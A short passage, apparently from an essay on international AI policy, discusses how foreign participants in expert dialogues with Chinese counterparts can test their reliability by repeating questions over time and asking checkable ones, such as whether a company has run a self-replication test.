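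Organised dialogues between experts are more artificial, because the Chinese participants know that foreigners will report what they say. But a foreign participant can ask what "human control" would require of a laboratory, and ask the same person again a year later. She can also ask about things she can check, such as whether a particular company has run a self-replication test. If those answers prove accurate, she has some reason to trust that person's account of what worries officials.
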